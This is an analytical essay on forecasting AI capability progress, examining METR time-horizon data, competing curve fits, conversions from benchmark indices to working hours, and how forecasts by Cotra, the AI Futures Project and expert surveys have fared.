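METR's published data contain one clear increase in pace, which can't show whether more will follow. If every researcher gets a capable assistant, the pace of progress could double once and then stay at the new rate. If the assistants keep improving fast enough, it could double again. *Iron Makes Iron* points out that AI developers have long used AI to improve AI, so we can infer little about the strength of this feedback loop from the fact that it exists. Scores from several more generations of models, with figures for the money and computing power used to develop them, would be much better evidence.

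Benchmark scores may also overstate progress outside the tests. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and the acceleration could be smaller on work that is harder to grade. But the index may also understate progress. METR notes that AI's mathematics scores have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve famous problems that had been open for decades.

### Hundreds of mathematics papers

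Mathematics offers a way to measure scientific output without relying on researchers' own reports of their productivity. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, more than a single specialist could write in a career. Many came with formal proofs in Lean, but OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors.

Checking the remainder could take years. A mathematician who needed a week for each manuscript and worked 46 weeks a year would take almost 16 years to read all 722. Formal proofs remove most of this work because a program can verify that a theorem follows from its assumptions. Someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one the paper claims to prove, and the program can't determine whether the theorem is new or whether anyone will use it.

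The manuscripts also differ greatly in importance, which a count doesn't reflect. Many of the FrontierMath Erdős solutions came from this release, so at least some of the manuscripts contain results that mathematicians wanted. Specialists will have to read the others and build on them before it is clear how many of those do too.

The release does not show how much faster mathematics is now advancing, because other mathematicians have had little time to use the results. Cunningham and Nate Rush have proposed a broader measure in a METR note on public records of discoveries in mathematics, cybersecurity and algorithms. A lasting rise in the rate of discoveries would be stronger evidence than one large batch, if the records separated important results from routine ones.

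## Forecasting the curve from benchmark and deployment data

METR's finding that AI had sped up Anthropic's research surprised many forecasters, although they had been watching the same capability curves for years. Extending a curve into the future takes a series of choices, and people who choose differently can get dates that are years apart. A careful forecast goes through these steps in order:

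1. Choose a scale with room above the expert baseline.
2. Fit only the models that were the best of their time.
3. Compare several shapes of curve.
4. Test each shape on models that came out after the data used to fit it.
5. Widen the interval to allow for errors in the measurements.
6. Convert the result from benchmark tasks to real work.

### A scale with room to grow

GPQA Diamond is nearly saturated, so forecasters use the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's time horizon, which have no maximum. Recent progress has been linear on the index and exponential in time horizon, although both cover much the same models. Whether AI is "improving exponentially" therefore depends partly on the scale, as Lewis argues.

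The time-horizon scale can also hide a change of pace. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, and they report that their version of the horizon predicts held-out results better than METR's. On METR's original suite, the best horizon grew about tenfold in the 23 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly within that 2-to-30-minute range. It then grew fivefold in nine months, to Claude Opus 4.5, in a range where longer tasks are harder. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, ability sped up by more than the horizon chart shows.

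### Fitting only the best models

Companies also release small, cheap models, so a curve through every model would partly reflect what they choose to sell. Forecasters usually keep only the models that set a record when they came out, but a record may be partly due to luck. If ten models are equally good, the highest of their ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. This bias raises the whole curve without changing its slope, as long as the errors stay the same size. METR's errors have grown as its tasks have become too easy, so luck could make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't.

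METR skips some releases for lack of capacity, so its data may be missing a record-setting model. It also did not retest models from before 2023 on its newer suite, so a curve going back to 2019 has to join results from two sets of tasks. Several recent models have longer time horizons on the newer set than on the older one.

### Has the curve already bent?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took the 15 record-setting models on the original suite, up to November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve:

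h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. The curve starts exponential, is steepest at its inflection point and then levels off. Kwa and colleagues had reported an inflection far in the future, but Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

Measured in minutes, Ge and colleagues' curve also fits more closely, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. This comparison favours their curve because they fitted it to the horizon in minutes, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, predicting 8 for a model that manages 4 adds 16 to the squared error, while predicting 140 for a model that manages 160 adds 400. On a log scale the first mistake is much larger,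 because it is off by a factor of two and the second by only 14%. A fit in minutes therefore follows the last few models closely and almost ignores the earlier ones.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. They also tested the curve, which has one more parameter than the exponential, on the same data they had used to fit it. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile the forecasts are, not to replace them.

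Later models provide a better test. On the original suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes in August. A straight line between them gives 114 minutes on 6 June. A logistic curve is symmetrical, so its ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. An inflection on that date therefore implies a ceiling of about 228 minutes, or 3.8 hours.

On its newer suite, METR has since measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview, roughly three and four times that ceiling. With that suite's values for o3 and GPT-5, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 5.4 hours. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, so that model alone doesn't quite rule the curve out, but the Mythos measurement makes it very unlikely. Even on the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the newest model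 in Ge and colleagues' data, had reached 289 minutes.

### One method after another

Ge and colleagues also propose a model in which progress comes from two technologies:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Both b, the ability of the base model, and r, the reasoning that companies have trained into models since late 2024, are logistic curves. The r term applies only to reasoning models. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for b and 6 June 2026 for r. On this account, base ability levelled off because larger training runs became too expensive, and reasoning then kept total ability growing.

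This version is harder to refute. It stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and flattens only afterwards. If base ability had nearly levelled off by then, the horizon could at most double, because reasoning would already have made half of its final contribution. At the original seven-month doubling time, GPT-5's 138-minute horizon would have grown to about 6.8 hours by July 2026, so the ceiling would be at most about 14 hours. GPT-5's estimated horizon is 55% longer on the newer suite, and the same adjustment raises that limit to about 21 hours. METR's standard tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long.

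The best index score has kept to its earlier trend, and the November update by Kinniment and colleagues reportedly still shows exponential growth. This is some evidence against a plateau since July, but a plateau that began in the summer would hardly be visible yet.

The comparison of curve shapes within the two-part model is not very informative. Ge and colleagues report an error of 204 with logistic curves and 2,875 with exponential ones. But the exponential version reduces to METR's own curve when γ₂ is zero, and that curve has an error of only 340, so the larger error probably comes from the fitting method, which fits results on individual tasks rather than the horizons.

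Their main argument holds despite these problems. They prove that when several technologies multiply one another and each follows a logistic curve, the total can grow quickly until the last one levels off. In the simplest case, with two equal technologies, the doubling time doubles once the first levels off. Anyone who extends an exponential is therefore assuming that someone will find the next technology in time.

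The record since 2024 fits this view. Index scores have risen more than twice as fast across all models as among models not trained to reason, so one new method accounts for much of the recent pace. The doubling time of METR's time horizons has also become shorter. If progress depends on a series of methods, new ones have so far arrived quickly enough to replace the old ones. That may continue, but we can't tell from the chart of past horizons.

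### Growth that speeds up

Horizons could also grow faster than exponentially. One argument is that a system able to do any human task would have an infinite horizon. Cotra gives a practical reason in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). People can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among several programmers, but they can divide a month-long project, and they nearly always divide one that takes years. Once agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage others by splitting much larger projects into pieces of that size. The horizon, measured in hours of one person's work, would then rise sharply.

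Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. There may also be few genuine tasks longer than a month, since METR doesn't count a project as one long task if people could easily divide it. In that case, evaluators would run out of tasks for measuring the horizon before it became infinite.

A simple way to model accelerating growth is to make each doubling 10% shorter than the one before. If the first takes 4 months, the next takes 3.6, then 3.2, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then take a total of 4/0.1 = 40 months, after which the horizon is infinite. Ge and colleagues report that Kwa and colleagues tried a different curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date and found that an ordinary exponential fitted much better.

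The table extends several curves from the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with the single logistic curve for comparison.

| Shape of curve | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, inflection in June 2025 (original suite) | Under 4 hours | Under 4 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 36 hours | 117 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 4 months | 81 hours | About 650 hours |
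| First doubling in 4 months, each later one 10% shorter | 100 hours | About 3,300 hours |

Assuming about 167 working hours in a month, the last two curves reach four months and 20 months of work by the end of 2027. At the end of 2026 they differ by less than 25%, far too little for METR to detect. A forecaster who prefers the faster curve today is therefore relying on an argument about the future rather than a better fit to the data.

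The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, ran into the same problem. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call the disagreement over accelerating growth one of the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons. Another weakness is that nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work. They track the speed-up minus one, because a speed-up of one means AI gives no help. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, doubling the extra 0.5 makes them twice as fast, and doubling it again makes them three times as fast.

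### Tests on later models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. A forecaster using the long-run doubling time of seven months would have predicted 3.3 hours for February 2026, and one using the faster exponential trend since 2024, which doubled every four months, would have predicted 8 hours. METR's estimate was 12 hours. The faster trend came closest, and METR's original trend was too slow but still closer than the single logistic curve.

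Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on their capability scale. A straight line fitted to scores up to September 2024 slightly underestimated scores over the following year. They deliberately chose the worst cutoff for the forecast, just as reasoning models appeared, and every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. Tests like this can show which curve shape has predicted scores well so far, but they can't predict when a new method will appear or an old one will start to yield less.

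*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* shows how quickly such forecasts can go out of date. It extended both trends to a month of work by someone new to the project, and forecast the end of 2027 on the faster trend and the end of 2029 on the slower one. Starting from a 12-hour time horizon in February 2026, the same doubling times give May 2027 and April 2028. The essay advises against extending the trends much beyond a month of work, because AI would by then be doing a significant part of AI research and probably speeding it up.

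### How wide the interval should be

Errors in the starting point change the forecast date fairly little if the horizon doubles every four months. ErnestScribbler found that errors in human working times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months. The table shows how different errors would move the date at which AI reaches a 50% success rate on month-long tasks.

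| Assumption | Date for month-long tasks |
|---|---|
| 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every 4 months | May 2027 |
| Starting horizon anywhere in its 95% interval (5.3 to 66 hours) | July 2026 to October 2027 |
| Human times wrong by a factor of 2.3 | December 2026 to October 2027 |
| Doubling time 10% shorter or longer | March to June 2027 |
| Doubling time anywhere from 89 days to 7 months | January 2027 to April 2028 |

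These errors can add up, so an interval that accounts for all of them would be wider than any row in the table. The growth rate matters more the further ahead one looks. A 10% error in doubling time moves the date for month-long tasks by about six weeks and a date ten doublings away by four months. An error in the starting horizon moves both dates by the same amount.

### From index points to working hours

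METR's horizons become unreliable above 16 hours, so forecasters now often estimate them from index scores. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon:

new horizon = old horizon × 2^(points gained / 5)

At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months. The 16-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra would correspond to a horizon about nine times as long.

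To test a similar conversion, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon using a random 60% of the models with known horizons, then checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation (an R² of 0.85), compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond scores and a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data.

The conversion works less well for distant dates, because it turns small errors in capability into large errors in hours. Ho and colleagues' formula is

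horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

so a capability estimate that is 0.2 too high doubles the horizon. They forecast a capability of about 4.4 for October 2028. The formula converts this to roughly 1,900 hours, or 48 forty-hour weeks, while their text gives 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30.

Converting index scores to task lengths also assumes that the relationship between them in older models holds for new ones. According to Naam, Todd used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR has no standard tasks long enough to check this estimate. If companies now train more for the benchmarks in the index than for long projects, a one-point gain in the index would correspond to a smaller increase in task length than before.

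### From benchmarks to the workplace

Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon is about nine hours by this conversion but 16 minutes on the company's own research tasks. A forecast of real work has to allow for this 33-fold gap, whatever its cause. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both horizons double every four months, the workplace horizon is 20 months behind. For Google, the gap is 41-fold and the delay is 21 months.

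The delay stays at 20 months only if both horizons grow equally fast. If workplace horizons doubled every six months instead, the gap would double every year, and agents would need 30 months to reach nine hours on real tasks.

Naam says that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check because they cover two ranges of task length. From March to October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If typical tasks in these ranges take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the two rates determine METR's success curve for both months.

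| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the success curve (β) | 1.0 | 0.66 | – |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The curve of success rate against task length became flatter, so the 50% horizon grew nearly as fast as on METR's tasks while the 80% horizon hardly grew. This would explain why Naam finds slow progress in data in which success on long tasks doubled. Agents may have become better at hard tasks without becoming more reliable on easy ones. Or researchers may have started giving them more tasks that are vague or impossible, which would also flatten the curve.

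The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data because they come from extending the curve well beyond it. If agents had completed 33% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and its doubling time less than eight months. The table shows what different rates would mean for month-long tasks, starting from October 2026.

| Tasks | Success rate | Horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time | Date for month-long tasks |
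|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 80% | 9 hours | 4 months | March 2028 |
| OpenAI's own | 50% | 2.2 hours | 5 months | May 2029 |
| OpenAI's own | 80% | 16 minutes | 4 months | November 2029 |
| OpenAI's own | 80% | 16 minutes | 8 months | December 2032 |
| OpenAI's own | 80% | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |

The last row shows how much the estimates depend on seven months of data from one company, and it isn't a serious forecast. Monthly success rates for short tasks, excluding impossible ones, would narrow the range of estimates more than another benchmark would.

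A single conversion factor also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code to run finished models. The odds of success were 11 times as high for monitoring as for writing this code. If the tasks were equally long and the slope were 1, that would be a difference of 3.5 doublings, or 14 months at four months per doubling, so a laboratory could hand over one part of its research to agents more than a year before another.

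### Cotra and AI 2027

Few forecasts of AI progress have reached their date, so it is hard to know which forecasters to trust. Cotra made one of the clearest forecasts on 14 January 2026. She estimated that the longest 50% time horizon of any model at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By February, Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours. It had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and four of them reliably. Cotra then raised her estimate to more than 100 hours.

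METR's standard tasks can't confirm either number. If horizons kept doubling every 110 to 131 days after February, they would reach about 70 to 100 hours by the end of December. That is above Cotra's original range and close to her revised guess. One such miss is weak evidence of poor judgment, because 40% of outcomes should fall outside a range like hers. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. That is now very unlikely, because OpenAI's November report still describes people as central to the work.

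*AI 2027*, a scenario that the leaders of the AI Futures Project published in 2025, has instead overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, newer data had raised their figure to about 75%. The original 65% also depends on how they combined the predictions. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and the median was 84%.

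In the scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who were assessing their own forecast, calculate that this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65% of the scenario's pace, and from about August 2027 to December 2028 at 75%. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay these dates unless AI itself sped up research.

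### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The same group has moved its forecasts several times in 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, lowering the required horizon brings the date forward by about six months on its own.

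In August, one forecaster gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029, at which point a company would do better with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. METR then published its findings about Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all its contributors now expect such a system to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

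METR's estimates imply that by November AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. The group also estimates that this speed-up came five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, even though most measurable progress had lagged behind it.

The November forecast is based on several methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI does gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group also took the simulated futures from its full model and kept only those in which AI's contribution matched METR's estimate. Their median was February 2027, or somewhat later if the group also required AI's speed-up in May to be 1.2.

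The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, since most of the methods rely on figures from one company. Keeping only the futures that match METR's estimate also treats that estimate as certain, despite its wide range. If the total acceleration were a factor of 1.4, as Ord suggests, and AI caused 80% of it, the factor due to AI would be 1.3 instead of 1.7.

If a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7, then evidence that is ten times more likely if the speed-up is that large than if it is smaller should raise the probability to 29%. Raising it to 50% would take evidence about 24 times more likely. The November forecasters also had other evidence and used their own judgment, so they may have good reasons for moving further, but the filtered model alone doesn't justify such a large shift.

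In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi made only minor changes to his expectations. He points out that six weeks earlier, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

### Surveys and crowds

Large surveys give much later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted, cites one in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116, so the newer medians for these similar-sounding milestones are still 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question about the same milestone can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

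The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it beats nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

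Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait for general AI on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, has shrunk from 50 years to about five. In July 2026, the site's forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general system.

Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project's standard for automating white-collar work is at least as demanding as the institute's, because it requires AI to beat top experts at virtually every task. Yet the project gives roughly even odds that AI will meet that standard before 2028, more than 20 years before the institute's median. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before METR's report, but the panel already knew about several years of rapid progress on benchmarks. The two groups seem to disagree about whether that progress will carry over to whole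 jobs.

### The record so far

| Forecast | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues' seven-month trend, from February 2025 | 3.3 hours by February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Ge and colleagues' single logistic curve | Never much above 3.8 hours | At least 16 hours, on a newer suite |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | At least 16 hours by May; the trend implies 70–100 by December |
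| *AI 2027*, published in 2025 | A detailed schedule | About 75% of the predicted pace |
| Kokotajlo's model, August 2026 | Less than a 4% chance that AI speeds up progress at least 1.7-fold by November | About 1.7-fold at Anthropic, on METR's estimate |

Four of these five forecasts were too low, or probably will be. Because all four missed the same burst of progress, they are weaker evidence of a general bias than four independent errors would be. If progress slowed in 2027, forecasters who had just moved their dates earlier would probably all overestimate it.

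The surveys may already show a consistent bias. If forecasters expect to move a date earlier next year, they should move it now, so a well-calibrated forecast is as likely to move later as earlier. Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. But these methods draw on the same news, and too few of their forecasts can be checked yet to show whether the dates are still too late or are now too early.
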